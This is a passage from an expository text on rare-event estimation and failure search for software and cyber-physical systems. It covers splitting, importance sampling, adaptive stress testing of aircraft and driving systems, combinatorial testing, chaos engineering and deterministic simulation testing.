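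Suppose p is 10^-6 and the engineer uses six levels, each with a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 copies at each level. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives a standard approximation for the squared relative error, which is the sum over the levels of

(1 − p_k)/(p_k · M)

Each level contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The six levels together contribute 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Naive sampling needs 1/(10^-6 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million runs, for the same error, while splitting scores only 6,000 copies.

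The number of levels matters, although a wide range works. The table divides the same 6,000 copies in different ways.

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Copies per level | Ideal relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive sampling) | 10^-6 | 6,000 | 1,290% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 500 | 23% |
| 60 | 0.79 | 100 | 39% |

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) cites a recommended range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the fraction kept, which agrees with these figures.

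Splitting actually takes more than 6,000 runs, because perturbing a copy usually means running the system again. If each copy needs 100 small perturbations, the total is about 500,000 runs, still only a thirty-seventh of what naive sampling needs. The error is also larger than 23%, because copies of the same survivor resemble each other and so provide less information than independent runs would.

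### Splitting for neural networks

Formal verification checks whether any input in a given range makes a neural network break a rule. It takes a great deal of computation for large networks, and if such an input exists, the engineer still does not learn whether failures are common or almost impossible. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed using splitting to estimate the probability of breaking the rule instead.

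Their examples include a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, and an image classifier. The classifier's score is the gap that Bai and colleagues measured for handwritten digits, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means the classifier is closer to a mistake. The algorithm draws small random changes to an image, then keeps and duplicates those with the highest scores. It perturbs the duplicates using Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes a small further change, rejects it if the score falls below the threshold, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that keeps the duplicates consistent with the original distribution of changes.

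A network may have no failing inputs, and the threshold would then keep rising forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. If each level keeps a tenth of the copies and the minimum is 10^-20, the method stops after about twenty levels. They report that it matched the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks.

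A result that finds a failure is more trustworthy than a result of zero, because the engineer has an input that demonstrates the failure. A zero guarantees only that the estimate would have been below the minimum. The true probability may be above that minimum if all the copies ended up in the wrong place.

### Splitting for a wireless network

For a simulation that unfolds over time, engineers can save the state of a run when it passes a threshold and restart it from there several times with fresh random events. López applied this to a simulated wireless link whose capacity fluctuates under stress. A run failed if its delay reached 100 milliseconds and stayed at or above that level for five seconds. A score tracked progress towards failure, rising from 0 to 1 as the delay approached 100 milliseconds and from 1 to 2 as the five seconds ran out. The thresholds after the start were 0.1, 1,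 1.5 and 2, so each marked a recognisable stage of the failure.

With a budget of five million time steps, naive sampling could complete only about 4,167 one-minute runs, so its smallest possible nonzero estimate was 2.4 × 10^-4. Splitting gave estimates several orders of magnitude lower with the same budget. There were too few naive runs to check estimates that low, so the experiment is better evidence that splitting can produce them than that they are accurate.

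The saved states can also be used to compare recovery settings. López restarted runs from the moment the delay became critical and tried different settings, with 25 continuations for each. The simulator then selected the setting that best balanced the risk of further deterioration against the cost of a faster recovery. Having more settings to choose from often reduced the failure probability. An ordinary test programme would rarely reach these states, so it would have little chance to make this comparison.

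Fixed thresholds can leave one level much harder to pass than the others. López addresses this by running copies at each level until a required number, S, have passed. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, calculate that this makes each factor too large by a proportion of about (1 − p_k)/S. These errors add up across levels. Six levels, each with a probability of 0.1 and 100 required successes, would make the final estimate about 5% too high, which is small compared with the other errors in such a study.

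### Simulated driving

Driving is a natural application because road tests are slow and dangerous, and the time left before a collision can serve as a score. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a complete driving system, from camera images to steering, on a simulated motorway. They trained models of human drivers on videos of real motorway traffic and built a distribution of driving styles from a group of these models. They then used the cross-entropy method to alter both this distribution and the starting positions and speeds of the other vehicles.

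The tuned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. The simulator also ran faster than real time, so the total gain over road testing was 10 to 300 times per processor. The gain from importance sampling alone is far smaller than the factor of about 600,000 in the normal example, where the failure region was simple and one-dimensional. O'Kelly and colleagues pointed out that engineers can also use the weights to rank the dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, then fix the most likely ones first.

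In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. Most driving is uneventful and the vehicles learn nothing from it, so the team removed the uneventful parts from the training data and joined the critical moments together. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for driverless vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of a critical moment.

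The weights keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose that in a given situation a real driver cuts in once in 10,000 times and the simulated driver does so once in ten. The manoeuvre then multiplies the weight of the run by 1/1,000. The other vehicles behave naturally the rest of the time, which leaves the weight unchanged and keeps it from becoming a product of thousands of ratios. Feng and colleagues tested a real automated vehicle on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated surrounding traffic, and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

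Two leaders of that work, Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, have since helped write a more cautious paper. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing in simulation alone can severely underestimate risk, because the simulated vehicle and traffic differ from the real ones. It proposes that developers prove that the remaining risk is below a stated limit, then lower the limit step by step. This is a research programme, not yet a method, but it shifts attention from the number of simulated miles to how far developers can trust the simulator.

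### Misleading scores and separate failure regions

Splitting and the cross-entropy method both use the score to direct sampling toward failure. López requires a score that rises, on average, as the system approaches failure. The delay on a wireless link meets this requirement because a queue takes time to build up. The UK flight-plan system had no such score. Every plan that did not stop the system would have tied at the first level, so splitting would have been no better than naive sampling.

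A misleading score does more harm than a flat one. If the score is the distance to the vehicle ahead, splitting will multiply the runs in which the test car follows too closely and discard a run in which the road ahead is clear but a lorry is approaching from the side.

Even with a good score, splitting can miss a failure that begins in an unusual way. Suppose a system can fail by two routes, each with a probability of 10^-6. One route develops gradually through the six levels. The other needs an initial condition that occurs once in 10,000 runs, after which 1% of runs fail. About 90% of the time, none of the first 1,000 copies will have the unusual condition, and the estimate will be about half the true value. The remaining estimates will be several times too high, which makes the average correct. Repeating the whole procedure and comparing the answers is a sensible check, but there is a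 37% chance that ten repetitions will all miss the second route.

Helal and Elvira's subset adaptive importance sampling uses several proposals at once to handle separate failure regions. It raises the threshold in stages, as splitting does, and assigns each promising sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it. It then adapts each proposal to the samples assigned to it. The weights compare the true distribution with the average of all the proposals, so one proposal can compensate for gaps in another.

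They tested it on a standard problem with four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10^-5. An earlier method that also used four proposals found only two of the regions. Its estimate averaged 5.3 × 10^-5 and varied by 45% between runs, while the new method's averaged 6.3 × 10^-5 and varied by about 5%. The new method still needs enough proposals. With 200 samples per proposal in each round, its error was 4.5% with four proposals and 34% with two. Engineers testing real software do not know how many failure regions to expect, so they may use too few proposals.

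### High dimension

A weight is the product of one ratio for each independent input variable, so small errors in the proposal multiply. Suppose the true distribution is normal in every dimension and the proposal's mean is off by 0.3 standard deviations in each. The uneven weights then reduce the effective sample size by a factor of about 2.5 in 10 dimensions and about 8,000 in 100 dimensions, where a handful of draws receive nearly all the weight.

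Webb and colleagues chose splitting over importance sampling for this reason, since an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Splitting avoids the weights, but its perturbations must explore a high-dimensional space without constantly falling below the threshold, and this exploration can become very slow.

Helal and Elvira measured the effect on a system that fails when the sum of d standard normal variables, divided by √d, exceeds 3.5. The true failure probability is 2.33 × 10^-4 for every dimension d.

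| Method | Estimate in 20 dimensions | Estimate in 80 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation with a single proposal | 5.7 × 10^-4 | 5.6 × 10^-12 |
| Cross-entropy with several proposals | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 4.8 × 10^-4 |
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |

The first method's estimate in 80 dimensions was about 42 million times too low. Its standard deviation across runs was only half of that estimate, so an engineer who checked only whether the runs agreed would have missed the error. The new method stayed within 10% of the true value, but the test problem was smooth and had a single failure region, which made it easy for a high-dimensional problem. A driving simulator with dozens of vehicles, or a program that reads whole files, is much less regular.

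### Errors in the simulator and the input model

All these methods estimate the failure probability of a simulated system under an assumed distribution of inputs. If the simulation or the distribution is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and using a more efficient method won't correct it.

In the earlier example, the normal distribution gave the load a probability of 2.9 × 10^-7 of exceeding 5. If one observation in 10,000 actually comes from a disturbed state in which the load's standard deviation is three times as large, the true failure probability is about 5 × 10^-6, or about 18 times as high. An engineer who fitted the normal distribution to 1,000 observations would have had a 90% chance of seeing none from the disturbed state. Importance sampling would still report an error of 7.5%, because that figure measures only the randomness of the simulation.

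Rare-event methods are especially prone to this problem because they concentrate simulation where data are scarcest. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their models of human drivers on videos of ordinary traffic, but their estimate depends on how the simulated drivers behave in the seconds before a crash. They accept that the result is meaningful only if engineers can estimate the real distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour.

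The same difficulty arises when a neural network replaces the simulator. López and Azarbahram trained a neural network to continue a sequence of network states, so that splitting could run without a physical model. Most recorded data come from quiet periods, so a neural network trained on them may reproduce average behaviour but omit the rare paths that lead to failure. López and Azarbahram recommend choosing more training examples from critical periods. This helps if the records contain such periods, but it cannot add examples of a kind of failure that has never occurred.

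Engineers can check a simulator against reality only for events that are common enough to count, such as hard braking or minor collisions. He and colleagues suggest using data to model only the conditions that do not depend on the system, such as the weather. They would assume the worst reasonably possible behaviour from people who react to the system, including those who try to defeat its safety measures. The calculation then gives a pessimistic limit on the risk, and that limit depends on who decides what behaviour is reasonably possible.

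## Searching for the most likely failure

An engineer who doubts a simulator's probabilities can still use it to look for failures. One failing run is enough to start a repair, because the engineer can replay it, judge whether it could happen in reality and find the fault that caused it. The tests can then focus on the conditions that are hardest for the system, although the share of tests that fail no longer estimates the failure probability p.

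### Falsification

Falsification is the search for any input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. The score, which specialists call robustness, is

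120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

and a negative score means that the car has broken the requirement. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and scores 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.2, which is a failure. Looking for a failure has become a matter of making one number as small as possible by adjusting ten others, and general-purpose optimisation programs can do that.

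Those programs work only with numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a language model, and gave it the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier runs and the moment at which each run came closest to failure. The model proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and the process repeats. They tested this on 21 requirements from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. On 14 of them, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically found a failure in the first simulation, when a numerical optimiser has no earlier results to use. Presumably it helped that the model had learned what words such as "throttle" mean. The comparison counts only simulations, not the computation needed to run the language model, and the model may have seen these public benchmarks in training.

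Knowing what inputs mean could also help in testing programs that have no useful score. A language model might suggest trying duplicate waypoint names on a flight-plan system, for example, although the UK system's human testers tried them too and still missed the failure.

Falsification is often too easy. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out that an oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. A search that accepts any failure may return many such cases.

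### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment, and at each time step the environment produces a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's change of course. Engineers supply a probability for each disturbance. In naive sampling, the simulator draws the disturbances at random. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses them, and its goal is to maximise the probability of the whole sequence,

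p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_T)

subject to the run ending in failure. The program uses reinforcement learning, which means that it improves its choices by trial and error to increase a total reward. The reward has three parts:

1. At each step, add the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an improbable disturbance lowers the total more.
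2. If the run ends in failure, add a fixed bonus.
3. If the run ends without failure, subtract the distance by which it missed, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

Here are three invented runs of three steps each, with the bonus set to zero.

| Run | Probabilities of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −6.9 | Collision | −6.9 |
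| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | −9.4 | Collision | −9.4 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | Miss by 200 metres | −200.3 |

Run A has the highest reward, because its disturbances have a joint probability of one in 1,000, compared with about one in 12,000 for run B. But if run C had missed by only 5 metres, its total reward would have been −5.3, higher than that of either collision. The bonus must be large enough to prevent this. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect by subtracting a large constant (10,000 in one of their examples) from the reward of every run that ends without failure.

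The distance matters most early in the search, when no run has failed yet and the program needs another measure of progress. In an example with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues use the final distance between car and pedestrian, and the program soon learns to move the pedestrian towards the car.

Lee and colleagues used an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences. At each branching point it either tries a new disturbance or follows the known one with the highest value of

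Q + c · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to the branching point and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this disturbance there. The second term is larger for neglected disturbances, and the constant c determines how much weight they get.

Splitting restarts runs from saved states, but Lee and colleagues had a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. They instead controlled the random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates all its random events. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start.

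### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. In September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to TCAS, the system then in use. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

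| Search | Encounters searched | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 runs, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 runs, from 22 encounters |

For the comparisons with TCAS, two simulators ran side by side on the same seeds, and the program received a reward for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. Naive sampling found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the tree search.

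Several of the two-aircraft failures happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react. By the time the pilot responded to an instruction to climb, that aircraft was below the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this weakness and were working on it for both systems. Other failures involved barely credible behaviour, such as pilots manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it.

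The search also exposed a trade-off in the design. ACAS X issues alerts later than TCAS does, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but gives pilots less time to react when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then steered the aircraft towards one, so the 18 failures in 100 encounters overstate the risk. In simulations of almost six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had an estimated near-collision probability of 1.7 × 10^-4 per encounter. This is about a thousand times lower than 18% and 20% lower than the figure for TCAS.

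The other 82 encounters are hard to interpret, because either no near collision was possible from those positions or the algorithm failed to find one. Koren and colleagues warn that the method can return a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, and that it needs accurate models of everyone involved. Some of the simulated pilots, for instance, suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer in reality than in their model, because real pilots receive traffic warnings that the model left out.

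A tree search has to start over for each new starting position. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable program to test a ship's collision-avoidance system by steering several other ships towards it. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course, which keeps the other ships' behaviour plausible. They report that the program worked across different encounters and still worked when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

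### Learning from weaker versions

Some tests show only whether a system failed, with no measure of how close it came to guide the search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with programs that had learned to control a simulated car and a simulated human body. After about 300,000 training episodes, the body fell over only once in about 110,000 attempts. Testing the final version at random would produce too few falls to reveal a pattern, but earlier versions had fallen far more often, and the training records showed when those falls happened.

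Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They explain why this can work with a simplified case in which the chance of failure is a product,

g(x) · h(v)

where g is the difficulty of the starting conditions x, and h is the weakness of version v. If an early version fails a thousand times as often as the final one, it provides a thousand times as many examples from which to learn g. The network may estimate h badly for the final version, but this does not change which starting conditions rank as hardest. To find a failure, the method draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the final version only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a new batch until something fails.

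| Task | Random tests to find a failure | Directed tests to find a failure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Keeping the body upright | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

These are medians over five trained programs per task. When Uesato and colleagues included the time to train the predictor, the gains in computing hours were 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the body.

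They also used the predictor to choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three at 95% confidence then took 750 tests instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the body. These gains, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the gains for finding a failure, because a search can keep returning to the most dangerous conditions while an estimate must also sample the milder conditions in which failures sometimes occur.

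The method assumes that the final version's failures are related to those of earlier versions. If training has removed the old failures and left a different kind, the predictor will direct tests to the wrong places. In one case, Uesato and colleagues reran every starting position from which the body had fallen in training and saw no falls, although the version they tested could still fall from other positions.

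More recent methods rely less on the first prediction. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the predictor as test results come in. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and, if those tasks reveal no failures, spreads the tests evenly over the possible inputs.

### From found failures to a probability

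Suppose one system has a single failing sequence of disturbances, with a probability of 10^-6, and another has a million failing sequences, each with a probability of 10^-9. The second system fails a thousand times as often, but a search for the most likely failure makes the first look worse. As Koren and colleagues point out, no other single failure can be more probable than the most likely one, but this puts no useful limit on the total probability of failure.

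When disturbances vary continuously, the figure for a single failure is easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give one near collision a probability density of 5.3 × 10^-18. A density is not a probability, and its value depends on the units. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that readers may take such figures as evidence of exceptionally low risk. In their test problem, an aircraft drifts sideways in ten random gusts, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. A flight with no drift has a density of about 1.7 × 10^11 if the unit is metres and 1.7 × 10^-9 if it is centimetres.

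Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, combine adaptive stress testing with importance sampling to obtain a real probability:

1. Train a program to choose the most likely disturbances that lead to failure from any starting position.
2. Run the simulator again with random disturbances. At each step, add the program's chosen disturbance to the random one with a probability of 95%, and otherwise leave the random one unchanged.
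3. Weight the runs and average the weights, as in any importance sampling. Each weight is a ratio of two densities, so the units cancel.

In the test problem, the aircraft does not correct its course and fails if it lands too far to either side of the runway's centre line. The exact probability of failure is 4.0 × 10^-13, so naive sampling would produce one failure in about 2.5 trillion landings on average. With 25,000 training runs and ten million weighted runs, the new method gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10^-13, 19% too low. The standard error was 1.4 × 10^-13, or 42% of the estimate.

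That is a good result for such a rare event, but the problem is very simple. Leaving 5% of the disturbances unchanged limits the weight to 20 per step, but over ten steps the limit is 20^10, or about ten trillion, so a few enormous weights can still dominate the estimate. Longer runs make this worse.

Lipkis and Agogino also found that using a partly trained program consistently leads engineers to underestimate the probability of failure, because the resulting proposal distribution misses some failures. To turn found failures into a probability, an engineer needs realistic probabilities for the disturbances and a record of how the search altered them. The engineer also needs some reason to believe the search has reached every important kind of failure, which is usually the hardest requirement to meet.

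### Failure rates in tests of driving systems

Some researchers publish failure rates without making this conversion. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that report such rates with no evidence that they match outcomes on real roads. One of its examples is the Carla Leaderboard, which ranks driving programs by their performance in a simulator. The leaderboard adds up failures from easy, difficult and unrealistic situations, with no explanation of how the mixture relates to real traffic.

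Accident counts can also mislead when many of the accidents are near-duplicates or the fault of other vehicles. The test generator DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of these were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Another generator, AV-Fuzzer, produced 192 accidents, and manual analysis found other vehicles at fault in 151 of them. In a third case, the other vehicles started from random positions and held a constant speed, and they were at fault in all 1,109 accidents.

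Li and colleagues recommend short tests in which everyone else obeys the traffic rules and the car under test must give way. They choose situations that the car is physically able to handle, so any failure is clearly the car's fault. This is a sound way to find faults, but it cannot measure the risk to passengers, because real drivers break the rules. Adaptive stress testing can include reckless drivers and account for how rare they are, if someone has measured how rare they are.

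Li and colleagues also question the assumption that a car that passes a difficult test will pass easier ones. They tested eight openly available driving programs, and most behaved too inconsistently to justify that assumption. An engineer who searches the hardest situations and finds no failure therefore cannot conclude that the easier ones are safe.

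## Injecting faults and overload into running systems

The searches described so far need a simulator and a list of possible disturbances. Engineers who run databases and cloud services often start from past failures instead. They study which problems have combined to bring systems down, then cause similar problems on purpose.

### What serious failures are made of

Serious failures of well-tested software usually need more than one thing to go wrong. *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems*, by Hecht, Hecht and Wallace, describes a study that graded failures in the Space Shuttle's avionics software from 1 (a threat to safety) to 5 (the least effect on the mission). Rare events caused every grade 1 failure whose cause the analysts could identify. Failures in grades 1 and 2 that involved rare events typically took two of them together (an average of 1.95 per report). Rare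 events were not the main cause in grades 4 and 5, possibly because developers test less critical code less thoroughly and leave ordinary faults in it.

Hecht and colleagues also cite an experiment for NASA in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that calculated acceleration from six sensors, up to three of which might have failed. The versions handled a single failed sensor in just over 99% of tests. A second failed sensor raised the failure rate more than tenfold, and with three failed sensors the program failed in most tests.

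Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have counted how many conditions must coincide to trigger a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have revealed 97% of the faults, and the most complicated failure required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of these studies required more than six. The UK flight-plan failure of 2023, which required at least six, would be at the top of this range.

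The medical figure may be too optimistic, because only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and complicated failures are harder to document.

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used distributed data systems, in which many machines share the work. Of these failures, 77% needed more than one input event, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine, but 90% needed no more than three. When a failure needed several events, their order mattered in 88% of cases. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, although these systems often run on far more.

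Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software detected a non-fatal error but handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong in the 48 catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| A trivial mistake in the error handler, such as leaving it empty | 35% |
| A handler that would fail whenever it ran | 23% |
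| A handler that did not allow for a complicated situation | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

In one trivial case, an error handler in MapReduce, a data-processing system, contained only a log message and the comment "TODO". When the rare error occurred, it took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out all the errors that software handled correctly. The 92% is therefore the share of catastrophes that involved a bad handler, not the chance that a given handler is bad. The sample is also uneven, since 21 of the 48 catastrophes came from one database, HBase. But Hecht and colleagues cite a French telephone switch with a similar pattern. Its code for handling exceptions was 20% smaller than its code for switching calls, yet contributed about two and a half times as much to the failures that brought the system down.

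Tests that follow the operational profile rarely run such code, so they are poor at finding this kind of fault.

### Covering every combination of a few factors

If no failure needs more than t conditions, testers do not have to try every combination of settings. They only have to make sure that every combination of t values occurs in some test. Combinatorial testing does this in four steps:

1. List the parameters and a few values for each. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, divide the range into groups that the program should treat alike.
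2. Choose t.
3. Use a tool to build a covering array, which is a list of tests that includes every combination of t values at least once.
4. Run each test and check the result.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give a small example with three settings of two values each. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Network protocol | Processor | Operating system |
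|---|---|---|---|
| A | IPv4 | Intel | Windows |
| B | IPv4 | AMD | Linux |
| C | IPv6 | Intel | Linux |
| D | IPv6 | AMD | Windows |

Three pairs of settings with four combinations each make twelve pairs of values. Each test covers three of them, so four tests is the minimum. In general, k parameters with v values each have C(k, t) · v^t combinations of t values, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from k. One test covers C(k, t) of these combinations, so the minimum number of tests is

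v^t

The real number is somewhat higher because tests overlap. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three settings. Twenty settings with ten values each have 10^20 combinations. For that system, 180 tests cover every combination for any two settings, about 20,000 cover any four, and covering any six takes at least a million.

The method improves on random testing by less than these figures suggest. If a system has 20 settings with ten possible values each, about 30,000 uniformly random tests would give a 95% chance of trying one particular combination of four values. The method improves much more on tests that imitate ordinary use. If each of the four values occurs independently in 1% of real cases, all four occur together in one case in 100 million.

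Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report on ten commercial projects in which one team chose tests by hand and another used pairwise testing. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, a coauthor, ran the comparison and heads a company that sells tools for this kind of testing.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing every combination of four to six values "effectively exhaustive", but says that nothing guarantees finding every defect. In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, and most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied depended on that order. Some failures also depend on indirect factors, such as timing or the state of the operating system. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved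 in Failures*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) expect combinatorial tests to find these failures only if the indirect factors are present during testing. The testers must also have included the right parameter in the list of those to test.

### Breaking parts of a live service

Crashes, lost connections and power cuts do not fit easily into a table of settings, so engineers cause them directly. This is fault injection. Netflix, the video company, popularised doing it in a live service with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen servers, and the practice became known as chaos engineering. A typical experiment goes like this:

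1. Choose a measure of whether customers are getting service, such as the share of requests that succeed.
2. Predict that it will stay in its normal range if a particular component fails.
3. Make the component fail, at first for a small part of the traffic.
4. Restore the component at once if the measure leaves its normal range. Otherwise, extend the failure to more of the traffic.
5. Repair any weakness and repeat the experiment regularly, because the software keeps changing.

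Engineers do this in production because a test copy often has a different configuration, which can make the results less realistic.

Google extends the method to its staff and procedures. Its annual Disaster Recovery Testing exercise, or DiRT, lasts several days and involves hundreds of employees. In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near the company's Californian headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters itself. Some teams had moved their services from the data centre to their own workstations to avoid the outage, but disconnecting the headquarters cut those services off. The loss of the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over emergency duty, but redirecting the alerts to them required a system that was down.

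The exercises exposed weaknesses that no test of the software alone would have found. In the first, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40 callers.

### Running a whole system from one seed

A failure in a live service is hard to investigate because engineers can rarely recreate the exact timing of events. Deterministic simulation testing solves this by running an entire distributed system in a single process. It simulates the network, disks and clock, and uses a random number generator for every random choice, such as how long a message takes to arrive. The generator starts from a single number, called the seed. Running the same code with the same seed repeats the same events in the same order.

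The best-known example is FoundationDB, a database that Apple and Snowflake use. Its developers wrote the simulator before they wrote the database. A test run works as follows:

1. Use the seed to choose the number of machines, their configuration, the workload and the mix of faults.
2. Start the real database code on the simulated machines and send it transactions.
3. Crash machines, cut connections, delay messages and corrupt data that a disk has not finished saving.
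4. At marked points in the code, do something unusual but permissible, such as returning an error from an operation that normally succeeds. The developers call this "buggification".
5. Check throughout that the data are consistent. After the worst faults, restore the simulated hardware and check that the database recovers.
6. If a check fails, keep the seed and replay the run with more detailed logging.

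When nothing is happening, the simulated clock jumps to the next event, so long idle periods take almost no computing time. Developers can also count how many runs reached a given rare condition, such as a full buffer, and adjust the injected faults if too few did.

Suppose a failure occurs only when two independent delays coincide, and each delay affects one operation in 10,000. The delays coincide once in 100 million operations. If the simulator delays one operation in ten at each point, they coincide once in a hundred. Simulation testers do not apply importance-sampling weights, because they are trying to find the failure and seldom know how often each delay happens in real use. But they have to keep fault rates moderate, because a system that crashes constantly never reaches most of its interesting states.

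Yuan and colleagues' findings suggest that small simulated clusters are enough to test for many faults. The failures they studied needed few machines to occur. Of these failures, 74% were certain to occur once the right events happened in the right order, and unit tests, which each exercise a small piece of the program, could reproduce 77%.

Apple's CloudKit service ran FoundationDB for more than 500,000 disk-years without any data corruption. By the 3/n bound, this would limit corruption to about 6 × 10^-6 cases per disk-year at 95% confidence if the disk-years were independent and the software unchanged, but neither is true. There is also no comparable database built without the simulator, so it is unclear how much of this record is due to simulation.

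The method is hard to adopt because all the code must be deterministic. FoundationDB's developers avoided ordinary multithreading and wrote their own extension to the C++ programming language. Their simulator cannot test other companies' software, and it does not reliably reveal performance problems. It can also model the outside world incorrectly, and several bugs reached FoundationDB because operating systems guaranteed less than the developers believed. Later systems tested with this method include TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions. Antithesis, a company founded by former FoundationDB engineers, tries to make the method easier to adopt by running ordinary software inside a deterministic virtual machine.

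### Load testing and metastable failure

In a load test, engineers send a system more and more requests until responses become too slow or start to fail. The load at that point is the system's capacity. Companies usually run their services below this level and expect a brief overload to end when the extra traffic stops.

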